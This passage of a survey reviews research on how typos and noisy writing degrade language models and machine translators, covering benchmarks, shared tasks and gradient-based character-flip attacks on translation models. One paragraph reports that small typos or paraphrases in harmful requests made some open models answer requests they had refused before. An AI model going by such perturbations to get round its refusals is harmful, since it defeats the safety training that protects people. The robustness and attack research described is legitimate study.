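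4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again and repeats the process until it has made the required number of typos.

At least 15 people in each of twelve languages judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive program that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. English raters accepted an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences and 4.8 of the naive program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. English raters still found the typos in a third of MulTypo's sentences unnatural, partly because some sentences had typos in 40% or 70% of their words.

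Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on both kinds of typo and on real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories. The table shows the model's average scores in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task and share of words altered | Naive typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 10% | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 |
| School mathematics, 40% | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| School mathematics, 70% | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |
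| Translation, 10% | 35.47 | 35.20 | 35.35 |
| Translation, 40% | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |
| Translation, 70% | 24.21 | 22.47 | 29.68 |

MulTypo's errors did the least damage in 12 of the 15 comparisons across all five tasks. In a second test, with Qwen3-4B, the naive typos did significantly more damage than MulTypo's at every noise level in mathematics and reading comprehension. The difference was significant in translation only when 70% of the words had typos, and it was not significant at any noise level in natural language inference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones.

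The Wikipedia errors don't fit this explanation well, because they are the most authentic of the three but harmed translation more than the naive typos did at the two higher rates. One reason may be that the collection includes edits that replaced a word with another of different meaning. MulTypo's rules also make its errors easier to recover from for reasons unrelated to training. It leaves first letters alone, and Rayner and colleagues found that people too are slowed most by errors at the beginning of a word. It also leaves numbers alone, and changing a number in a mathematics problem would change the problem itself. Exposure in training is a plausible cause of the newer models' robustness, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

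### Losses by task, size and language

The main MulTypo experiment covered 18 open models, with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words of each test item. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 in three sizes each, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, both before and after instruction tuning (the further training that teaches a model to follow requests). The three worked examples in each prompt also contained typos, but the instructions did not.

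Zhao and colleagues found that typos lowered performance in all three model families, by amounts that depended strongly on the task. With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed in natural language inference but fell from just over 50% to about 45% in reading comprehension. In school mathematics, it fell from about 40% to about 27% with typos in 70% of the words. Qwen3's accuracy in competition mathematics also fell, most heavily in Bengali and Russian. Mathematics may be so vulnerable because a solution depends on each step, so a model that misreads one detail is likely to get the answer wrong.

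Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their performance. The table gives the average loss of the instruction-tuned models across all tasks when 10% of the words had typos.

| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

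Gemma and OLMo improve steadily with size, but Qwen doesn't. This agrees with the translation results, where size helped but was not the only factor.

Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and misspelled text but did not make the models less sensitive to typos. The tuned models often lost as many points as the untuned ones, or more. For example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to about 33% on school mathematics when 40% of the words had typos. This is weak evidence that tuning makes models more fragile, because a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen slightly but did not change the gap between clean and misspelled input.

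The effect of typos also depended on the language. At 10%, Gemma lost 11.9% of its performance in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German. In English its score rose by 2.0%, though small differences in these averages can be chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently the most robust language, but Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in German, French or Russian.

Gemma was more robust to typos when translating from English than into English. Since the typos are in the source text, this means that it handles misspelled English better than misspelled text in other languages. Qwen and OLMo showed the same tendency, especially with languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own scripts and less training text.

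Peters and Martins report slopes for translation from and into English, covering four other languages and four types of error. GPT-3.5 lost less quality when the source was English in 14 of the 16 comparisons, whereas OPUS lost more in all 16. COMET scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but such a consistent reversal is unlikely to be an artefact. An OPUS model is trained on equal amounts of both its languages, while most LLMs are trained on far more English than any other language. If training on a language makes a model more robust to typos in it, LLMs should have an advantage in English that OPUS lacks.

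### Better than older models, worse than on clean text

Peters and Martins call the newer systems "far more robust", while Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos "consistently degrade" performance. Both can be right, because Peters and Martins compare new systems with an older type that loses much more, while Zhao and colleagues compare each new model with its own performance on clean text. Even GPT-3.5 had a negative slope for every type of error in every translation direction. Zhao and colleagues tested no older models, so their results can't show whether there has been progress.

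The effect of typos also depends on the task. A misread word usually spoils only part of a translated sentence and lowers the score slightly, but it can make a mathematics answer entirely wrong. When the share of words with MulTypo errors rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma-3-4B lost 16% of its translation score and 28% of its mathematics score. Translation tests therefore overestimate how robust LLMs are to typos in general, while reasoning tests underestimate how robust they are when translating.

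### Commercial models and models from 2026

The models in the MulTypo experiment are small compared with the leading commercial ones. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same program to test two large models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and two small ones. These are the percentages of problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

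| Words with typos | None | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |

The large models lost about six points at the heaviest noise level, and the small ones lost about 19. At 10% noise, which is more than most native writers produce, all four lost between one and three points.

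Zhu and colleagues report much larger losses for an even newer model. They tested GPT-5.4 on four tasks: GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and two tests of common sense. When 10% of the words each contained one neighbouring-key error, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.8%. The study used only 100 questions per task for these models, so the apparent harm from longer reasoning could partly be due to chance, but a loss of nine points or more probably isn't.

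There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. MulTypo does not put typos in numbers, which Zhu and colleagues found were behind most of the failures in GSM8K. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, also vary a great deal between experiments. Swaps in 10% of the words lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0% in the main test, but only from 69.4% to 68.2% in a separate experiment with 500 problems.

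*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that typos alone lowered the score of another commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, by about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. A harsher measure in the paper also covers split words, merged words, extra spaces and other edits, and counts only the most damaging type of edit for each of six tests. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points, GPT-5 with its reasoning kept to a minimum lost 9.3, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.4 and Qwen3-4B lost 9.3. Three experts and an LLM checked samples of the altered questions and judged that all crucial information had survived in 99.8% of their judgments, so missing information is unlikely to explain these losses.

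This evidence suggests that the leading models are not much more robust than small ones, which conflicts with the GSM8K table above. The types of edit may partly explain the conflict, since splitting and merging words are not keyboard errors. Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. When two models score similarly on clean questions, the one with the higher score may therefore not be the better choice for people who type carelessly.

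*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a similar test of general knowledge fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had a one-letter typo, and to 68.8% when 75% did. Going from no typos to 5% therefore lowered accuracy more than going from 5% to 75%. Moradi and Samwald had reported something similar for BERT, but in most other experiments the losses grow roughly in proportion to the noise, as in the GSM8K table. It would be unwise to generalise from this result to the effect of a single typo.

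These typos are all placed at random. Someone with access to a model's gradients can place them where they do more harm, as *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) did with reasoning problems.

### Japanese and Korean typing errors

A typo can do far more damage in Japanese than in English. People usually type Japanese words in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor converts them into Japanese characters. If someone swaps the last two letters of "sanka" (participation) and types "sanak", the whole word is replaced by two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

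*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven open models of 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B and several models specialised in Japanese. It used 384 multiple-choice questions and altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in each. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions, 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and 54.2% with wrong keystrokes.

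Three other kinds of error made almost no difference. Average accuracy stayed between 60.5% and 61.0% when the editor chose a wrong word with the same pronunciation, turned English words into Japanese characters, or produced double-width letters and digits. One model still answered a question correctly after "currently" became "original sin", which sounds the same in Japanese.

Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually gives enough information. But these errors can occur only in certain words. The wrong-word errors came from a fixed list of homophones, and the other two kinds affect only Roman letters and digits. Many everyday questions contain none of these. Several models had exactly the same accuracy on the test of common sense with and without the errors, as one would expect if most of the questions had not changed.

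*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B on exam questions. Errors in the individual letters that make up a Korean syllable block lowered the models' accuracy more than missing spaces did. This fits GPT-3.5's poor results with misspelled Korean and suggests that such errors remain a problem for much larger models.

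### Misspelled instructions

An LLM translator receives an instruction as well as a sentence to translate, and users can misspell either. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) put errors only in the instruction, as in "Tranzlate dhiss from", and left the names of the two languages and the source sentence intact. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each translated 500 passages from Czech to Ukrainian, German to English and English to Chinese.

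Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy or informal wording, and random letter changes had the strongest effect of all. Schmidtová and colleagues measured how closely translation quality followed the similarity between the flawed instruction and the original. The correlation was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.49 for common spelling mistakes and 0.18 for the simplified phrasing of a language learner. They too suggest that models cope better with common mistakes because their training data contained them. However, the correlations only show how consistently quality falls as errors accumulate, not the size of the drop.

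The choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors in it. A good instruction with a few mistakes could produce better translations than a poor one without any, and short instructions tended to be the least affected by errors. When scores fell, the translation itself had often barely changed, but the model had added an explanation, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores, however, were more likely to reflect worse translations. Even when random changes had made the instruction unreadable to people, the models often produced a valid translation, presumably because two language names and a sentence are enough to suggest the task.

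Liu and colleagues also found that typos interfere with following instructions. In IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey explicit rules, GPT-5.2 met all the requirements in 78.4% of requests. With typos in 70% of the words, this fell to 52.9%. In a different test, where an LLM judged whether the answers were better than a fixed alternative, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. Part of the larger drop may come from IFEval itself, because a typo can damage a keyword that the answer has to include, and the checking program accepts only the original spelling.

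### Typos combined with second-language English

People who write in a second language may make typos as well as use unusual grammar and word choice. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues used a rule-based program to rewrite English questions as a beginner with one of eight first languages might write them, then added typos.

Which of the two did more harm depended on the test. In IFEval, typos in 70% of the words cost all four models more than the rewriting did. In GSM8K, the rewriting hurt GPT-5.2 more. It solved 96.8% of the original problems, 87.4% after rewriting in the French style and 71.7% after rewriting in the Arabic style. Typos in 70% of the words lowered these last two figures to 80.7% and 64.6%. The researchers compared the combined loss with the sum of the two separate losses:

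$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{typos}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}.$$

On GSM8K, the average δ was close to zero, so the losses from the two kinds of error added up. On MMLU, it was clearly positive for Llama-3-8B, so the two kinds of error together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. On tests with free-form answers, the result varied by model.

However, the rewriting often damaged the questions. Two members of the research team compared a sample of rewritten prompts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. Between 27% and 40% of the prompts, depending on the first language imitated, had lost part of their meaning or some key information. Typos alone did this to 12% of prompts at the lightest level and 37% at the heaviest. Many of the wrong answers may therefore be reasonable responses to changed questions. Liu and colleagues also stress that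 the program's output is no substitute for real learners' writing.

### Typos in harmful requests

Developers train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but typos can also affect whether the models do so. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) made small, realistic changes to harmful requests, including typos and paraphrases, and gave them to several open models. The models then refused some requests they had previously answered unsafely, and gave unsafe answers to others they had previously refused.

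## Tests on noisy text that people actually wrote

Injecting errors into clean text leaves the rest of each sentence in standard language, but real online writing often combines misspellings with slang, unfamiliar names and missing punctuation. Michel and Neubig argued in *MTNT* (2018) that scrambling or replacing single words doesn't cover all of this. Their invented example, "#nlproc is actualy f*ing hARD tbh", contains only one plain misspelling. Google Translate's French version meant roughly "#nlproc is in the process of [f*ing] hard hb".

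### Collecting Reddit comments

MTNT stands for Machine Translation of Noisy Text. It consists of comments from the discussion site Reddit with professional translations, from English into French and Japanese and from each of these into English. Michel and Neubig chose the comments as follows:

1. They discarded comments that contained a web link, came from a bot or were plainly in another language.
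2. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word that never occurred in a large collection of clean text.
3. They trained a simple language model on the clean text and kept comments with at least one line that scored as less probable than 99% of the clean sentences.
4. They removed the most and least unusual of the remaining comments, drew 15,000 per language at random and sent them to translators.

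The translations varied in quality, so Michel and Neubig checked the test sentences by hand and kept about 1,000 for each direction. The rest became training data, with 36,058 examples for English to French but only about 6,000 for each direction between English and Japanese.

This procedure selects unusual text, which may not be misspelled. A comment with no typos can pass the filter if it discusses a new video game that the clean text never mentions.

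### How often people misspell words online

Michel and Neubig used Grammarly to count spelling and grammar errors in the English test sentences, and their own lists to count emoji and profanities. The table gives the number of each per 100 tokens.

| English text | Spelling | Grammar | Emoji | Profanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Comments on news sites | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
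| MTNT | 2.18 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Only about 2.2 tokens per 100 are misspelled, even though the filter favoured noisy comments. Belinkov and Bisk altered words at roughly twenty times that rate in their test of natural errors. The French figure is higher, at 4.6 per 100, but it comes from Microsoft Word, which seems to count names as errors and finds 2.8 per 100 even in French news.

A manual count gave similar results. For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) collected 1,922 English sentences from Reddit, chosen because they departed from standard English. Of the 27,971 tokens, 345 (1.2%) contained a spelling error. Bawden and Sagot counted phonetic spellings such as "wot" separately and found 566. Non-standard capitals affected 2,122 tokens, and differences in punctuation affected 2,500.

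### What the systems of 2018 got wrong

To set a baseline, Michel and Neubig trained recurrent subword models on standard data. From English to French, their model scored 33.5 BLEU on news, 33.0 on comments from news sites and 21.8 on MTNT. It did about as well on the comments as on the news, although the comments had three times as many spelling errors. From French to English, the model scored 28.9 on news and 23.3 on MTNT.

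One round of further training on MTNT's training data raised the MTNT scores to 29.7 and 30.3. Such fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a system to a new domain, meaning a new subject or style of text. But Michel and Neubig argued that noisy text is more than a new domain, because the adapted models still failed on very noisy sentences. One example is "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The adapted model translated this as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" The French has no spelling errors, so slang and loose word order are more likely causes of the mistake.

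Some of the low scores came from differences in tone. The models wrote "do not" where the reference had "don't", and used the formal French "votre" too often and the informal "tu" too rarely. BLEU counts these as errors even when the meaning is right.

### The 2019 competition

In 2019 the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) held a competition, or shared task, on robustness, which Li, Michel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*. Eleven teams submitted 23 systems to translate new Reddit comments that the organisers had collected in the same way as MTNT. Nearly all the systems were trained only on data from a fixed list.

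Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions, and human raters ranked its system first in three. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) reports how the score rose with each added component.

| System | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Michel and Neubig's baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
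| Large transformer, filtered general data | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| + MTNT training data and source labels | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| + back-translation and injected errors | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Four such models combined | 47.9 | 41.4 |

The source labels mark which collection each training sentence comes from. Back-translation uses an existing model to translate target-language text into the source language, then adds the resulting pairs to the training data.

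More than two-thirds of the improvement came from the first step, which involved no Reddit text. The baseline was an older type of network trained on 2.2 million sentence pairs, while the transformer was trained on about 36 million. Filtering the training data also added about five points from French to English on the original MTNT test set. About three of these came from removing sentence pairs in the wrong language, including some that had taught the model to copy the French instead of translating it. Another two came from removing pairs of very unequal length, which also stopped most of the cases where the model invented text. For example, before filtering, the model had translated a French sentence meaning "You got yourself a champion it seems!" as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!"

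The techniques aimed at noise had "little to no impact" on BLEU. These included special codes for capital letters, placeholders for emoji, and misspellings injected into the training data. Bérard and colleagues point out that the original test set contained only five emoji and 36 unusually capitalised words, too few to affect the score much, so the techniques may have worked without raising BLEU. Changing the quotation marks, however, raised the English–French score by five points, because the references used French angle quotes and the system did not.

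Li and colleagues view the noise techniques more favourably and conclude that the top systems needed them to improve further. They observe that Naver's system handled words in capitals especially well. NTT's team gained 1.4 points from Japanese to English and 0.7 in the other direction by using placeholders to copy emoji and similar symbols. None of these benefits concerns misspelled words.

The entry from Charles University in Prague gives the clearest evidence that most of the progress on Reddit comments came with better translation in general. Helcl, Libovický and Popel (2019), in *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task*, trained a large transformer on standard and back-translated text, leaving out a collection of online comments that they considered too noisy. Without any Reddit data in its training, the system beat the baseline on Reddit comments by 14.9 points from English to French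 and 17.0 from French to English. On newspaper text, it beat the same baseline by 10.1 and 14.0 points. Fine-tuning on MTNT added only 1.5 and 2.2 points, and the system finished second in both directions.

Helcl and colleagues also found a flaw in how MTNT was split into training and validation data. The sentences were apparently sorted alphabetically first, so every validation sentence began with "Y" or a later letter. The training data therefore lacked sentences beginning with "You", which are common in online discussions. The test sentences were unaffected, but fine-tuning might have produced larger gains with a proper split.

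### The 2020 competition

In 2020, the organisers shifted the emphasis to unfamiliar kinds of text. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two phases. Teams first had to translate text from domains they knew nothing about, then received about 10,000 sentence pairs to adapt their systems. The test sets were Reddit comments, transcripts of German speech, and comments by Wikipedia editors that the organisers had selected to provoke serious mistakes.

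Most teams entered systems they had built for the news translation task. Only Naver Labs and LIMSI, a French laboratory, worked specifically on robustness, and the organisers report no success from adding noise to the training data. Naver was also the only team to enter the second phase. The extra examples raised its score on Reddit comments from 13.3 to 15.3 for Japanese to English, and from 16.2 to 18.4 in the other direction. Its English to Japanese score on Wikipedia comments also rose, from 22.5 to 25.4, even though the extra examples for that language pair came from MTNT, which suggests that adapting to one kind of informal writing can help with another.

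Human raters also marked "catastrophic" errors, which seriously change the meaning, such as a reversed negation or a wrong name. They found such errors in 36% to 51% of the machine translations of Reddit comments and in up to 76% of those of Wikipedia comments, but also in 16% to 23% of the professional reference translations of the same texts. The organisers suspect that raters misunderstood the guidelines and, for example, marked translations as errors for being offensive when the original comments were offensive too.

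### Larger models on the same comments

Peters and Martins ran the four systems from their typo experiments on MTNT. These are the COMET scores.

| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, fine-tuned on MTNT | 79.37 | 81.67 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned on MTNT | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

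GPT-3.5 led without any fine-tuning on MTNT. From English to French, it was 3.8 points ahead of OPUS, compared with 1.1 on the clean test sentences. If misspellings did as much harm as the synthetic letter swaps, a rate of 2.18% would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. Misspellings might then explain around half of the extra 2.7-point gap, with slang, names and subject matter accounting for the rest. Running a spelling corrector before translation lowered the scores of all four systems, which also suggests that spelling is not the main difficulty in MTNT.

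The estimate is rough because MTNT has no corrected version of each comment. Without one, researchers cannot measure how much better a system would have done if the spelling had been correct.

### Comparing a post with its corrected version

For their second test, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, paired with versions that people had cleaned up. They used 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish sentences, in which 6.9%, 8.9% and 7.7% of the words were noisy. The collection has no reference translations, so they needed measures that work without them.

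Let x_n be the noisy post and x_c its cleaned version, and let y_n and y_c be the system's translations of the two. Faux-BLEU treats the translation of the cleaned post as if it were the reference:

$$\text{faux-BLEU} = \text{BLEU}(y_n, y_c).$$

Faux-COMET does the same with COMET. Both measure how little the noise changed the output, so a system that mistranslates the clean and noisy versions in the same way gets a high score. Faux-BLEU also penalises a good translation for using different words.

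The third measure uses quality estimation (QE), in which a neural network scores a translation from the source sentence alone, without a reference. Peters and Martins scored both translations against the cleaned post and took the difference:

$$\Delta\text{QE} = \text{QE}(x_c, y_c) - \text{QE}(x_c, y_n).$$

A value near zero means the noise did little harm. The measure allows for different wording, but it depends on the neural judge being accurate on posts of this kind.

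| System | Faux-BLEU, English–German | Faux-COMET, English–German | ΔQE, English–German | ΔQE, German–English | ΔQE, English–Spanish | ΔQE, Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 82.1 | 81.81 | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 86.1 | 86.86 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 87.3 | 88.65 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.1 | 88.45 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

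The systems rank in the same order by ΔQE in every translation direction, with GPT-3.5 the most robust and OPUS the least. This is better evidence that newer systems cope with real noise than the MTNT scores are, because each system translates the same message twice. The other measures mostly agree, although OPUS, for example, had a higher faux-COMET score than NLLB from German to English (88.44 against 87.54).

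The gap between old and new systems is smaller on real posts than on text with injected typos. On real posts translated from English to German, OPUS lost about six times as much quality as GPT-3.5. In the synthetic test, its score fell 9 to 49 times as fast as GPT-3.5's, depending on the type of error. The noisy words in the real posts are probably not all typos, because collections like MultiLexNorm often standardise abbreviations and slang as well as misspellings, and even write out "lol" in full.

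### A corpus with all three parts

RoCS-MT pairs 1,922 noisy Reddit sentences with cleaned versions and reference translations. Bawden cleaned the sentences by hand, and professionals translated the cleaned versions into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. A system's translations of the noisy and cleaned versions can therefore be scored against the same reference, and the difference between the two scores shows the effect of the non-standard writing while the subject stays the same. A year after RoCS-MT, Peters and Martins described this kind of corpus as ideal but wrote that they knew of none.

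Bawden and Sagot used the corpus to test systems entered in WMT's 2023 general translation task. Many struggled with phonetic spellings, shortened words and words without vowels, such as "rlly". Common variants caused less trouble than rare ones, and systems that were better overall handled every type better. GPT-4 was clearly the best, though its training data may have included the Reddit posts. The cleaned versions fix everything at once, so if a sentence has a typo, an abbreviation and no full stop, comparing translations of the original and cleaned versions can't separate their effects.

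The style of the reference translations is also a choice. Bawden and Sagot asked for standard language, which could lower the score of a system that reproduces the writer's informality. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared how translators handled non-standard language in four collections of translated social media text, including RoCS-MT. Translators corrected spelling and grammar in all four, but their treatment of stretched words, capitals, abbreviations and hashtags varied between collections. LLMs scored higher when their instructions matched the collection's conventions. MTNT doesn't document its guidelines, although Helcl and colleagues report that its translators had to preserve the noise. Scores on MTNT may therefore depend partly on whether a system matches the translators' style.

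## Attacks that search for the most damaging edit to a source sentence

The errors described so far were either random or made by real writers. An attacker can instead search for the edit that most damages the translation, which comes closer to measuring worst-case robustness. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) developed such a search for models that read characters.

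In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. They released him when they realised their mistake. In Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*, a Facebook manager apologised for the error but did not explain it.

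Ebrahimi and colleagues write that the system mistook the word for another that differs by one letter. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Readers commenting on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested several causes, including a rare dictionary sense of the word the man actually wrote. No attacker was involved, but the case does show that some mistranslations are far more dangerous than others, a difference that BLEU does not measure.

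### Estimating the effect of an edit

The search builds on HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method devised for attacking text classifiers. It is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit text and look at the output.

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one place for every character in the alphabet V, holding a 1 in the place of the actual character and 0 everywhere else. Let x_ij be the vector for character j of word i. Let J(x, y) be the model's log-loss, which is high when the model gives the correct translation y a low probability. Replacing the letter a with the letter b, which the method calls a flip, takes 1 away in place a and adds 1 in place b. The edit is therefore a vector too:

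$$\vec v_{ijb} = (\ldots, 0, \underbrace{-1}_{a}, 0, \ldots, 0, \underbrace{+1}_{b}, 0, \ldots),$$

with zeros for all other characters in the sentence. For a small step v, the loss changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by v. Since only two entries of v are not zero, only two partial derivatives remain:

$$J(x+\vec v_{ijb},\, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}.$$

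Suppose that, at some position, the derivative of the loss is 0.1 for the current letter and 0.8 for "k". Changing that letter to "k" should then raise the loss by about 0.7. The attacker calculates this difference for every position and letter and picks the largest.

This method is fast because one run of the model and one gradient computation give all the derivatives. A 60-letter sentence in a 30-letter alphabet has 60 × 29 = 1,740 possible flips, and trying each one would take 1,740 runs.

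Other edits are combinations of flips. Swapping two adjacent letters takes two flips. Inserting a letter shifts the later ones to the right, so changing "past" to "pas!t" replaces "t" with "!" and the empty position after it with "t". Deleting a letter shifts the later ones to the left. For each edit, the attacker adds up the differences for all the positions that change.

The estimate is rough, because replacing a letter is not a small step. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one letter in every word of the German test sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true increases in loss. The estimate is good enough to find harmful edits, but the search can easily miss the most harmful one.

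### Combining several edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues used three ways to choose more than one edit:

- One-shot search finds the best edit for each word separately and makes them all at once. It needs only one gradient computation but ignores how the edits affect each other.
- Greedy search makes the single best edit in the whole sentence, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.
- Beam search keeps the five most promising altered sentences at each step instead of one. It ranks candidates by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit.

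Greedy and beam search could change up to 20% of the characters. All three attacks had to avoid edits that produce another word in the model's vocabulary. Otherwise an attack could turn German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and a different translation would be correct.

By changing the loss, the attacker can pursue different goals. In an untargeted attack, the aim is to spoil the translation as a whole. A controlled attack removes one chosen word t from it, and a targeted attack replaces t with another word, t′. If x′ is the altered sentence, the attacker maximises one of these:

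$$\text{untargeted: } J(x', y) \qquad \text{controlled: } J(x', y_t) \qquad \text{targeted: } -J(x', y_{t'}).$$

The minus sign in the last formula means that the attacker makes t′ more probable. A controlled attack could hide a name, or reverse the meaning of a sentence by removing "not".

### Chosen edits against random ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked charCNN translators that they had trained on TED talks, the same kind of system and data that Belinkov and Bisk used. In the untargeted attack, they made one edit in every word. The table gives the BLEU scores for edits chosen with gradients and for random edits.

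| Source language and edits | Flip | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, chosen | 4.27 | 4.74 | 4.99 | 4.87 |
| French, random | 6.98 | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.20 |
| German, chosen | 4.50 | 3.91 | 5.63 | 4.94 |
| German, random | 6.87 | 4.31 | 5.73 | 4.74 |
| Czech, chosen | 4.31 | 4.66 | 6.30 | 6.05 |
| Czech, random | 6.09 | 5.86 | 6.62 | 5.82 |

Edits chosen with gradients were hardly more damaging than random ones. In French, random insertions lowered the score from about 37.5 on clean text to 4.85, and gradient-chosen insertions lowered it to 4.74. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones. The gap between random and gradient-chosen edits was widest for flips, where a random attacker has many letters to choose from and usually picks a less harmful one.

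One typo in every word ruins almost all of the translation, so the average typos did about as much damage as the worst ones the attack could find. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that lowering BLEU is a poor test of an attack on such a brittle system, and that attacks should have more specific goals.

The difference between the random and gradient-guided attackers is much larger in the controlled attack. The random attacker made one of the four kinds of edit at a time until the chosen word disappeared from the translation. The gradient-guided attacker used greedy search.

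| Source language | Characters changed, chosen edits | Characters changed, random edits | Queries, chosen edits | Queries, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

An attacker using gradients could remove a word from a translation by changing about two characters, while an attacker making random changes needed five to eight. The two attacks took about the same time because computing and sorting gradients is slow.

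The character counts cover successful removals only, and they include cases where the rest of the translation fell apart. To judge whether an attack is precise, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the new translation T_adv with a perfect result T_p, which is the original translation T with only the chosen word blanked out. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha,$$

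where a higher α demands that more of the sentence survive. By this measure too, the gradient-guided attack was considerably more successful than the random one.

Targeted attacks, which try to replace a word in the translation with a specific new one, were harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues made them easier by using the model's second choice for that position as the new word. The success rate was less than a tenth as high when they used its hundredth choice. In one successful case, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English. The model was not very good even without the attack, and had translated the same man's other profession, violin maker, as "wizard maker".

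### Seq2Sick

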